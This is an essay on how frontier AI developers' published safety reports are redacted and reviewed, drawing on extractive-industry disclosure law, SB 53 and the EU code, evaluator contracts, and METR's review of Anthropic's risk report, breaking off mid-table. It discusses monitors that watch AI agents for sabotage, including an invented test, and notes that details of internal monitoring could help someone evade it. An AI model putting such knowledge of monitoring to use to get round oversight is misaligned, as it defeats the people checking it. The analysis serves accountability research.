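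The American dispute was about the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the law that also put mines' safety records into financial reports. The act required the SEC, the stock market regulator, to make listed oil, gas and mining companies report their payments to governments. In August 2012 the SEC issued a rule making each company publish its payments for every project. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main lobby group, sued together with the US Chamber of Commerce and others.

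Companies said that Angola, Cameroon, China and Qatar prohibited this kind of disclosure, so a company that obeyed the SEC might have to give up its business there. They also expected rivals that didn't have to report, including state-owned companies, to use the figures to work out the terms of the reporting companies' contracts and outbid them. The SEC accepted that refusing an exemption for those countries could cost companies billions of dollars.

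In *American Petroleum Institute v. SEC* (2013), a federal judge in Washington threw out the rule. The law required companies to file an annual report and the SEC to put a "compilation" of the information online as far as practicable. The judge held that the SEC had wrongly read this as an order to publish every company's report, when it could also be read to let companies file confidentially and the SEC publish a pooled summary. He also found that the SEC hadn't properly justified refusing the exemption. He decided only that Congress hadn't ruled out pooling, not that pooling was better. Legislators who want attributed publication of AI reports would be wise to say so explicitly.

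The API then proposed that companies file their payments confidentially and the SEC publish totals without names. The SEC refused. Its second rule, in June 2016, again required named reports for each project, because the SEC reasoned that people in a producing region couldn't use anonymous totals to hold a company or their own government to account. The rule allowed companies to apply for exemptions. Congress cancelled it in February 2017, before any company had to report under it.

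Meanwhile, a 2013 European Union law had tested the predictions by requiring large extractive companies to publish their payments by project, even in countries that prohibited disclosure. Total and BP then published what they paid in Angola, and Shell published what it paid in Qatar. Neither country is known to have expelled a company over the disclosures.

The evidence better supports the prediction about competition. Thomas Rauter's *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad* (2020) compared companies that had to publish with competitors that didn't. The companies that published paid more to host governments, invested less and won fewer extraction licences. The effects on payments and investment were stronger for companies at greater risk of public shaming. Higher payments to governments were part of what supporters of the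 rules wanted, but some business went to companies that remained anonymous. A disclosure rule for AI that covered only some frontier developers could have the same result.

The SEC's third rule, adopted in December 2020, gave each side part of what it wanted. Companies have to report publicly under their own names, and the first reports arrived in 2024. But a company can count all its operations in one state or province as a single project if they extract the same resource by the same method. This reveals less to competitors about any one contract but still lets residents see what the company paid in their state or province.

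An AI regulator could pool information within each company instead of across companies. Each developer would publish its total number of incidents under its own name, without saying which model or customer each one involved. Rivals would learn little about any particular weakness, and a developer that cut its incidents from 50 to 20 would get credit for the improvement.

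## Writing a redaction rule and checking the redactions

The main laws let a company that publishes a safety report under its own name decide which passages to leave out, and they contain little about how anyone could check that decision. A complete rule would specify the permitted grounds for removing a passage, who decides, what readers must be told about the gap, who may read the full text, who can contest a removal, and what happens if a removal was unjustified.

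Four texts matter most to frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day, but its audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026.

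| Design choice | California | New York and Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for removal | Trade secrets, the company's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | As in California | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
| Who decides first | The company | The company | The company |
| What readers must learn | The kind of redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | As in California | Nothing |
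| Who gets the full text | Nobody automatically, but the company must keep it for five years | Nobody automatically, but Illinois requires yearly audits from 2028 | The EU's AI Office |
| Who can contest a removal | No set procedure, but the attorney general can sue | No set procedure | No set procedure, but the AI Office can compare the versions |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | In New York, up to $1 million for a first violation | Fines under the AI Act, not the code |

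### The permitted grounds

As written, California's SB 53 sets fairly narrow grounds for redaction. It allows redactions that are "necessary to protect" a trade secret or one of the other listed interests. Embarrassment isn't on the list, and neither is general commercial sensitivity, which the EU code accepts.

In practice, almost anything can be a trade secret. Hattingh points out that the legal definition covers research ideas, computing power, business strategy and knowledge of what doesn't work. Even the fact that a company is pursuing a certain capability could qualify. Suppose a developer invents a very efficient safety test that a rival could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer could remove the whole description of the test and still comply with the law, and readers couldn't judge whether the test was any good.

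Hattingh was writing about the bills of September 2025, two weeks before California enacted SB 53, but the criticism also applies to the law, which has no exception for information that readers need. Hattingh proposes an exception under which a company could not cite trade secrecy to remove something the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. The company could still remove the passage to protect public safety or national security, and the law could exempt model weights by name. Hattingh found a similar idea in a proposed federal law on AI liability, which would let companies redact only trade secrets unrelated to a product's safety.

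This limit would sometimes force a company to publish a valuable secret. For example, the company would have to explain how it built a monitoring system if readers couldn't judge the system without knowing that. Supervised reading would do the company less harm. The law could let an independent evaluator read the passage and publish an opinion on it, and require publication of the passage only if the company refused. But readers would then have to trust the evaluator's judgment on the points that matter most, which Cotra objects to.

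Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes that each company publish its own redaction policy before anyone knows what a particular report will say. The policy would allow the company to remove key intellectual property that has little to do with risk, and possibly very dangerous information. Anthropic's safety framework already has a chapter on how the company redacts its risk reports. Outsiders can check redactions against a policy written in advance, but a company could write one loose enough to allow any redaction. Greenblatt therefore wants outside reviewers to say both whether each redaction follows the policy and whether it is reasonable.

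A rule also has to specify how much text a company can remove to protect one secret. US self-driving crash reports show what readers lose when a company can remove too much. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and it publishes the data. If a company claims that the written account of a crash contains confidential business information, the regulator withholds the whole account. In 2025 Tesla withheld the accounts of its robotaxi crashes in Austin, while its competitor Waymo published its own. Readers could see when a Tesla had crashed and whether anyone was hurt, but often not what the car had done. Waymo's accounts are good evidence that a company can describe a crash without revealing how its software works. An AI rule should let companies remove only the confidential words and figures from a passage.

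### The case for letting the company decide

All four texts let the company make the first decision, and the industry has reasonable arguments for this. A company knows its own secrets and what its rivals already know, whereas an official may not recognise a valuable detail. And if a company removes too much, it can publish the passage later, but nobody can take back a secret that an official released by mistake. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both misuse and competition as reasons not to publish everything.

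Sending the full text to a reviewer carries risks too. The reviewer could lose it, or take what they learned to a competitor. A court might also order the company to hand over documents once it has shared them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this danger could make developers reluctant to provide board minutes and unredacted reports. And if the company had to get every redaction approved before publishing, a report about a new model might come out months after the model.

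These are good reasons to let a company publish its redacted version without waiting for permission, and to keep a disputed passage secret until the dispute is settled, but they don't show that the company's decision should be final. Under Hattingh's own proposals, the company's redactions would stand at first, and a reviewer would step in only where one looked doubtful.

Hattingh mainly objects that nobody tests a company's trade secret claims. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when two parties litigate over it. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to treat doubtful cases as secrets, including when it wants to hide a passage for another reason. A law with no way to test these claims in effect treats them all as valid.

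SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note in their Carnegie Endowment study, but its redaction clause lets companies make redactions without verification. The researchers expect early choices in carrying out the law, such as how detailed safety frameworks should be, to shape how California manages AI risks for years. The same is probably true of early choices about redactions. If the state accepts thin explanations for them in the first two years, companies will treat those explanations as the standard, and they could later argue in court that they had come to rely on it. The study drew on people close to these decisions. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

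### What readers learn about the gap

SB 53 requires a company to describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only as far as the reasons for secrecy permit. Hattingh notes that the bills had no specific rules on what counts as a sufficient justification. Suppose a company removes two paragraphs about a system that watches its AI agents for bad behaviour. It could explain the removal in several ways:

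| The company's note | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Redacted to protect trade secrets" | Almost nothing |
| "Two paragraphs on how we trained our monitor, redacted to protect trade secrets" | Ask whether the training method matters |
| The same, plus "Our estimate of how often the monitor fails depends on this passage. An outside evaluator has read it." | Discount the estimate, and ask the evaluator about it |

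A competitor learns hardly anything more from the last note than from the second. The last note also commits the company to a statement that somebody could later prove false. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that wrote "no conclusion depends on this passage" when one did could be fined for the note.

Sometimes even a description of the redacted text reveals too much. A heading such as "Results of the new training method" would reveal to rivals that a new method exists. In such cases, the company could say only that it removed something, which conclusion the removal affects, and who has read the full version.

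The EU code has no such requirement. Its signatories agree to publish a "summarised version" of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. A summary doesn't mark its omissions, so readers can't tell whether the company dropped a passage because it was dull or because it was alarming. The Hiroshima questionnaire has the same weakness.

### Who reads the full text

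The EU code does much better here because officials can compare the summary with the original. Companies that sign the code give their full safety frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They normally also provide a full model report by the time the model goes on the market. The only redactions allowed in these copies are those that national security laws require. However, the code doesn't set out a procedure for ordering a company to restore a passage to the public version, so the value of this arrangement depends on what the office does with its copy.

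California only requires the company to keep the full text for five years. If the attorney general suspected an unjustified redaction, the state would need a reason to open an investigation before it could demand the document. The bills that Hattingh examined in New York, Michigan and Illinois let the attorney general ask for the full safety framework. But they did not require anyone to ask, and they did not specify what the attorney general could do after reading it.

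Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers will have to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The auditor would probably need to read the redacted parts to judge whether a company followed its framework. Hattingh doubted that audits like this would do much about trade secrets. The developer chooses the auditor, who has many other things to check and may know little about what rivals could copy. An auditor could still catch obvious abuses, such as a redaction that hides only a failed test.

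External evaluators have also checked redactions without a law requiring it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it read the redacted and unredacted drafts, got more evidence from the company in writing and in conversation, and commented on the redactions in its published review. This is close to what Greenblatt recommends, and it only requires the company to be willing. Greenblatt would also consider using several reviewers with different views of AI risk. They could qualify by paying a large deposit, collecting signatures or being appointed by a government, and might have to promise not to take money from any AI company for five years.

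Greenblatt acknowledges that giving outsiders the full text can cause problems inside the company. If employees expect a reviewer to quote an awkward finding, managers may stop circulating such findings, even among staff who need them. This version of the candour problem is a better argument for choosing reviewers carefully than for having none, because employees have to worry about leaks even without a reviewer.

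### Who can contest a removal

Hattingh's second fix is a procedure for challenging redactions. The company would send the attorney general its proposed redactions with a justification for each, and the attorney general would check them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objected to one, the company could defend it or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish the corrected version. Legislators could make this review compulsory or optional, and could assign it to an independent body instead of the attorney general.

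The United States has used such a procedure for hazardous chemicals since 1986, under the law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. A plant can keep a chemical's identity secret, but it must still name the general class of chemical. It must also explain to EPA why the identity is a trade secret, including how disclosure would harm its competitive position and why rivals couldn't identify the chemical by analysing the product. EPA receives one version with the name and one without. Anyone can petition the agency to release the name, and the agency has nine months to decide. The fine for a frivolous claim was set at $25,000 and has since risen with inflation. The system is strong because companies have to write down their reasons before anyone objects, but it would be slow for AI, since a developer may have replaced the model by the end of the nine months.

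The European Medicines Agency goes further and reviews redactions before publication. In 2016 it began publishing the clinical reports that drug companies submit when they apply to sell a medicine. A company proposes redactions and justifies each one, and the agency accepts or rejects them. In the first year it accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and about 0.01 percent of the roughly 1.3 million pages published contained a commercial redaction. Companies proposed too many redactions even though they knew a reviewer would read their justifications, so AI developers, whose redactions nobody routinely reviews, probably redact too much to at least the same degree. But reviewing redactions takes staff, and the agency suspended most publication at the end of 2018, when it was moving from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit. It began to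 resume publication only in 2023.

An AI regulator with few staff could review a random sample of redactions. Suppose ten of a company's 50 redactions are unjustified. An official who checks ten at random has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of the bad ones, and could then check the rest. The company can't know which redactions the official will pick, so it has a reason to be careful with all of them. If the company hides one crucial finding among 49 harmless redactions, though, the official has only a 20 percent chance of catching it. The official should therefore also check every redaction that affects a conclusion, and the company's note would have to identify those redactions.

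The public should be able to request a review too. Outside researchers may notice that a company has redacted a figure its competitors publish, or that a number in one report casts doubt on a redaction in another. A request wouldn't give them the redacted text, but it would require someone who has that text to re-examine the redaction.

### What happens if the removal was unjustified

In California, a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document can be fined up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. A document with an unjustified redaction is arguably not compliant, though no court has decided this.

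A fine alone may not do much to deter unjustified redactions. Suppose a company expects to lose $5 million in sales if customers read a certain passage, and the state has a 10 percent chance of discovering that the redaction was unjustified. A $1 million fine then costs the company $100,000 on average. Even if discovery were certain, the company would still gain by hiding the passage, because the fine is smaller than the lost sales.

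If the company must also publish the passage when it loses, its total loss if the state finds out is $6 million. Hiding the passage is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds about 83 percent. That threshold is still very high, though embarrassment at being caught or a larger fine would lower it. The example suggests that a legislature with limited political capital should use it to secure regular checks and an order to publish before higher fines.

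The order should also apply to other documents. If a reviewer finds that a company had no good reason to hide the failure rate of one monitoring system, the company should have to follow the ruling for similar figures in its later reports. Otherwise the same argument could start again every few months.

### Who controls an evaluator's report

The state laws mainly regulate what companies publish about themselves. When an outside evaluator writes the report, a contract usually determines who can redact what. In the autumn of 2026, the two best-known developers were negotiating such contracts.

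In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The ideas discussed included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Another source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what a reader needs to judge the risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

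Both companies disputed part of this account, and *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises their answers. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts. According to the sources, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

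The replies resolve only part of the dispute. Anthropic's exception for new firms covers the evaluators with the least bargaining power, and a firm that hopes for a second contract may not want to fight over the first report. OpenAI's answer depends on what counts as a large cut, and deleting one sentence can matter more than deleting ten pages.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. METR's published statements show how its rights have changed from one engagement to the next:

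| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Report on four companies, February to March | Remove or anonymise its own non-public facts, or leave silently before approving any | Mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant |
| Investigation at OpenAI, July to August | Redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work and its terms | How much the redactions mattered |
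| Review of Anthropic's misalignment chapter, on older terms | Veto the review or redact any part of it | That Anthropic had cut nothing |
| Work at Anthropic on the October terms | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |

The October terms guarantee METR the right to publish a redaction statement, so in its review of Anthropic's chapter on automated research, METR could tell readers that the review describes every redaction important to its conclusions. This is an improvement on the spring report. Jurkovic and colleagues had no such guarantee when they reviewed the misalignment chapter, and Anthropic could have cut their redaction statement along with everything else.

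But a guaranteed statement doesn't limit what the company can remove. Under the October terms, the company can remove any non-public information, which includes nearly everything an evaluator learns inside it. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research was an early test of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Amodei has proposed narrower limits. As Charnock and colleagues describe them, a company could redact information that is sensitive for security, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The last condition is the most useful but the hardest to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about how a company trains its models is often commercially sensitive too. "Commercially sensitive" is also a looser standard than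 the trade secrets in SB 53, because a company can consider a fact sensitive without being able to show that a rival would gain from it.

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside a company. The public could learn nothing, learn only that a review took place, read a summary of the findings, or read a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning. They warn that disclosing only that a review took place could create a false sense of security, since readers may take a company's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate. A summary allows some accountability, but outsiders can't check the evidence, and there may be pressure to leave out a near-miss because it did no harm.

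They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The company would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepts, how it plans to carry them out, and why it declined any others. They suggest that an evaluator could eventually send a government body a largely unredacted report in very serious cases that the company has failed to address.

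They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the reports that matter most. Still, an announced exit is much better than the unannounced one METR allowed in its spring pilot, because customers and journalists will at least know to ask why the company blocked the findings.

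The fairest objection to strict terms is that evaluators have no legal right of access, so a company that dislikes the terms can refuse, and outsiders then learn nothing. METR accepted weak terms in its early work for this reason, and its rights improved as companies got used to the arrangement. Greenblatt likewise suggests starting with pilots in which the company keeps full control over the information. Pilot terms could become permanent, so the contract should state when they expire.

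### Signs that a redaction rule is failing

A reader who can't see the missing text can still look for these signs:

- The company gives the same reason for every redaction, in the same words.
- Whole sections are missing where a name or a number would have been enough.
- The company hides a kind of result that its competitors publish.
- Good results appear with exact figures, and bad ones appear only in general terms.
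- No independent person has read both versions, or the person who has read them can't say whether the conclusions depend on the missing parts.
- Nobody has ever rejected a redaction, in any report.
- Passages stay hidden after the company has repaired the weakness or released the model that they describe.

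## How to tell whether published reports are informative

A company can publish an unredacted report and still tell readers very little. It may describe its safety work in terms so general that they would fit any company, or state a conclusion without giving the evidence. Readers can often notice these problems without access to confidential information.

### Five questions to ask

Suppose a company reports on a monitor that watches its AI agents for signs of sabotage. The table gives invented answers to five questions a reader could ask.

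| Question | Weak answer | Informative answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could the claim turn out to be wrong? | "We monitor our agents closely." | "The monitor reads every action of any agent that can change training code." |
| What is the evidence? | "The monitor did well in testing." | "It caught 46 of 50 acts of sabotage that a separate team planted." |
| Does the report cover models at work inside the company? | "We test every model before launch." | "Staff have used an unreleased model since March, and the monitor covers it." |
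| Can readers compare the result? | "We keep improving." | "It caught 41 of 50 on the same test last year." |
| Did the report come in time? | It came out three months after launch. | It came out before launch and describes the version that customers got. |

An employee or an outside evaluator could expose the informative answer in the first row if it were false. Nobody could show that the weak answer was false, because the company can decide afterwards what "closely" meant. Limits on test results matter for the same reason, since a company that sets no limit in advance can call almost any result acceptable. In the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reviewers found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that some frameworks lacked numerical limits, independent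 audits or a clear account of who decides.

A report needs enough detail for readers to judge how hard its tests were. Catching 46 of 50 planted attempts means little if the attempts were clumsy or the company trained the monitor on similar ones. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on how much they disclose. It found that companies usually publish test results but often give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and such overlap can inflate scores.

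Charnock and colleagues would ask about any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Inside the company, such a model may have access to training code or model weights that no customer could give it. A system card about the risks to customers can leave out this access.

Comparing results across years requires the same test each time and enough trials. The monitor's improvement from catching 41 of 50 attempts to catching 46 of 50 is encouraging but not conclusive. If its true catch rate were 87 percent in both years, chance alone would produce a rise of five or more about 9 percent of the time.

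When a report should be published depends on the decision it informs. A hospital needs test results before it buys a system, but for a model the developer uses internally, the important date is when staff get access. Charnock and colleagues suggest a new report on internal models whenever the company significantly changes how it uses them, and at least every 90 days. They cite a proposal to keep the work manageable by letting a company mostly reaffirm its last report if the risk has hardly changed.

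### What reviewers have found

The OECD gave a favourable early account of the first 19 Hiroshima reports. It described companies' practices by topic and didn't score them. For example, all the participants reported using several layers of safeguards. That may well be true, but it can't help a customer choose between them because they all gave the same answer.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical after reading 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages. They found that most described governance and risk management in general terms, with few figures. Thirteen companies described organisation-wide practices, ten also gave details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six as users, while the rest mixed the two or did something else. About a third relied on references to their own earlier answers.

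The OECD's web article *From black box AI to operational AI transparency* calls the reports "comparable, repeatable disclosures". Companies can repeat them every year, but these findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that they are comparable. Bogen and colleagues didn't score the reports either, so "few figures" is a judgment rather than a count. The 24 organisations also included telecoms operators and three firms with fewer than ten employees, so the finding may not describe frontier developers well.

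Wan and colleagues' index scores companies on 100 indicators, each with a definition and an example of a disclosure that would satisfy it. In the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM got 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, got 14.

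Changes in method explain part of the apparent rise and collapse in scores. In 2023 the researchers scored only what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies used them to publish new information. In 2025 they changed many of the indicators and added companies, including xAI. Scores also fell by very different amounts at companies scored in both 2024 and 2025. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

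Some of the decline is real, because companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its main model, but it published none of these in 2025.

The total score is a poor guide to safety reporting. Only ten of the 100 indicators come under the headings for risks and for safeguards built into the model, although a few others cover matters such as incident reporting and risk limits. Another 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. A company could therefore earn a respectable score while hardly mentioning dangerous capabilities. The index measures disclosure rather than conduct, so a company with a high score may still have unsafe practices.

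SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, used the simpler method of counting disclosures. It looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no model-specific result.

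The 3.6 percent figure gives a minor variant the same weight as a company's best model, and it combines releases from 2021 with releases from this year. It also can't show whether American companies do better, because SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese ones.

The companies could have tested their models without publishing the results, and other organisations test Chinese models too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, describes a state-backed research institute that invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July. The institute planned to issue certificates and publicise the results. The count is therefore much stronger evidence that these companies publish very little about safety than that they do little about it. A customer choosing a model has the same problem whether a company ran no tests or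 ran them and didn't publish them, because either way the customer has no results to use.

There is even less evidence about companies' internal models. Charnock and colleagues propose 15 questions about these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and give examples of companies that already publish some of the answers. They did not score any reports, so the examples show that companies can publish this kind of information, but not how often they do. Charnock and colleagues also warn that outsiders can't easily check a report about a model they can't use, so a developer could understate the risk.

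### METR checks one conclusion

Reading a single report closely can uncover faults that scores and counts miss. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, then one of its newest models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' work unaided might speed up dangerous science, including the development of AI itself. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR considered separately, for each main claim in the argument, whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed.

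Opus 4.6 scored too well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability for the tests to rule it out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, had a lower opinion of the model. But METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted this as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people thought the chance was below 50 percent and one gave no direct answer.

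Even 15 or 16 such answers would have shown little, because "below 50 percent" was the lowest option employees could choose. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40 percent, all 16 would have chosen the most reassuring answer. Asking a thousand people wouldn't solve this, since their answers still wouldn't show whether they meant 40 percent or 1 percent. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1 percent", or letting people enter any number.

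METR found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research that could be dangerous. That evidence depended on Anthropic having released the model. If Opus 4.6 had stayed inside the company, outsiders would have had much less evidence than METR did.

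METR had private access, but it didn't need it for everything it found:

| Fault | What a reader needed to find it |
|---|---|
| Only 16 people took part in the survey | Anthropic's published documents |
| Anthropic went back to the five people with worrying answers | The published system card |
| Partial automation could also speed up AI research dangerously | The published argument |
| Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | The published argument |
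| One person never directly answered the key question | Private correspondence |
| The lowest available answer was "below 50 percent" | The private survey questions |
| The survey's title and wording hinted at a reassuring answer | The private survey questions |

The third fault is in the logic, because Anthropic hadn't ruled out that progress could become much faster even if AI systems ran all the experiments and people still chose the direction of research. A careful reader of the public documents could therefore have seen that the argument was weak, but not that the summary of the survey was wrong.

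METR expected Anthropic to correct the summary and published a second version of its review that accounted for the expected changes. METR received the supporting material on 6 March and sent Anthropic the final versions of its review on 27 April, too late to help anyone deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 at launch. METR's advice on how to word the survey could still improve later reports.

Readers without special access have found faults in Anthropic's later work too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that Anthropic conceded versions of his criticisms at several points in the August report but didn't change the report's conclusions. He also thought it odd that Anthropic had left hacking out of the main threats it considered. Anyone can check both complaints against the published text.

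### Secrecy or lack of effort

Some reports may be thin because the interesting parts are confidential, and others because nobody required the company to write a better one or told it what a good one would contain.

The transparency index offers some evidence that companies put little effort into disclosure. When the researchers asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which they evidently didn't consider too sensitive to release. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them more with the researchers scored considerably higher than the others, though this could partly be because open companies are also more willing to take part.

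Five of the companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five came in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little to gain from a high one.

Secrecy is a better explanation for the lack of information about training data and computing power, the inputs companies disclose least about. IBM disclosed six things that no other company did, but it sells mainly to businesses and isn't competing to build the most capable model, so openness probably harms it less. AI21's reversal is also ambiguous, because the company may have stopped making the effort or may have decided that the figures for a newer model would help competitors more.

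Examples from frontier developers are more useful for judging what a frontier developer could publish. OpenAI has described how it monitors its coding agents for misalignment, although Charnock and colleagues warn that details of internal monitoring could help someone evade it. Anthropic disclosed that employees using Mythos Preview reported becoming four times as productive on average, information a company might prefer to hide. It also disclosed that it stress-tested the model's alignment for 24 hours before giving staff wide access.

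If one frontier developer has published a fact, a rival that calls the equivalent fact too sensitive should be able to explain how its case differs. The examples above don't prove that every detail is safe to publish.

Companies' own rules can make it hard to tell secrecy from lack of effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each kind of risk it tracks and its reasons for releasing a model. The same passage lets OpenAI redact or summarise results and safeguards, for example to protect intellectual property or safety. If a safeguard gets one vague paragraph, readers can't tell whether OpenAI shortened it for either of those reasons or had little to write.

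Readers can judge a report partly by how the company answers questions that involve no secrets, such as who can stop a launch or whether an outsider tested the model. If those answers are vague too, secrecy is probably not the reason. The Hiroshima reports fit this pattern, since their general descriptions of governance contain little that a competitor or an attacker could use. Companies also told the OECD that they weren't sure whether to describe their organisation or particular systems, and the questionnaire set no format or length. For governance reports, poor instructions and weak incentives therefore seem to explain more than confidentiality does.

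### When reporting becomes public relations

A company that chooses which facts to include can turn its safety report into an advertisement. Some proposals for encouraging companies to report could make this worse. The researchers who interviewed Hiroshima participants for the OECD suggested letting companies display a logo to show that they had taken part. Several participants thought that publishing even a modest report should be "celebrated rather than penalised". Rewarding participation makes some sense in a voluntary scheme, because a company that gets only criticism for its first report may not write a second. But if a vague report earns the same logo as a detailed one, companies have little reason to add detail.

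Standard questions are a partial remedy, because when every company has to answer the same question, readers can see who left it blank or marked it as not applicable. But the Hiroshima questionnaire had standard questions from the start, and companies still gave answers that were hard to compare. Questions that require a number, a date or a yes or no leave less room for advertising. For example, a company would find it much harder to answer "How many of the tests promised in your framework did you skip?" with a slogan than "How do you evaluate your systems?"

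Companies can also learn to give easy answers to standard questions. Some of the new disclosures in the 2024 index were simply statements that a company used no human labour to create its training data. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers could treat their proposed questions as a maximum and publish nothing beyond them.

The sentence with the mistake in Anthropic's survey summary was specific and answered the obvious question, but it made the result look slightly better than it was. Better questions wouldn't have prevented this. Finding the mistake took a reviewer who could ask what each participant had actually answered. The reviewer also had to be free to publish what it learned, and Anthropic could have vetoed this review.

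## The dispute over the redacted assessment of Anthropic in late 2026

METR read the private version of the chapter on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report and publicly explained how it compared with the published one. Readers without access to both versions could not have made that comparison themselves. Within a month, a committee of British MPs was asking Anthropic for evidence that METR had seen and the public hadn't.

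### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR set out to judge how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next, the company may have less and less time to test a model before its successor arrives. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic could decline individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not try the unreleased models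 itself and had not asked to.

On 5 November METR published its conclusion. Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear answers, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. The estimate depends a lot on how one analyses the scores:

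| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
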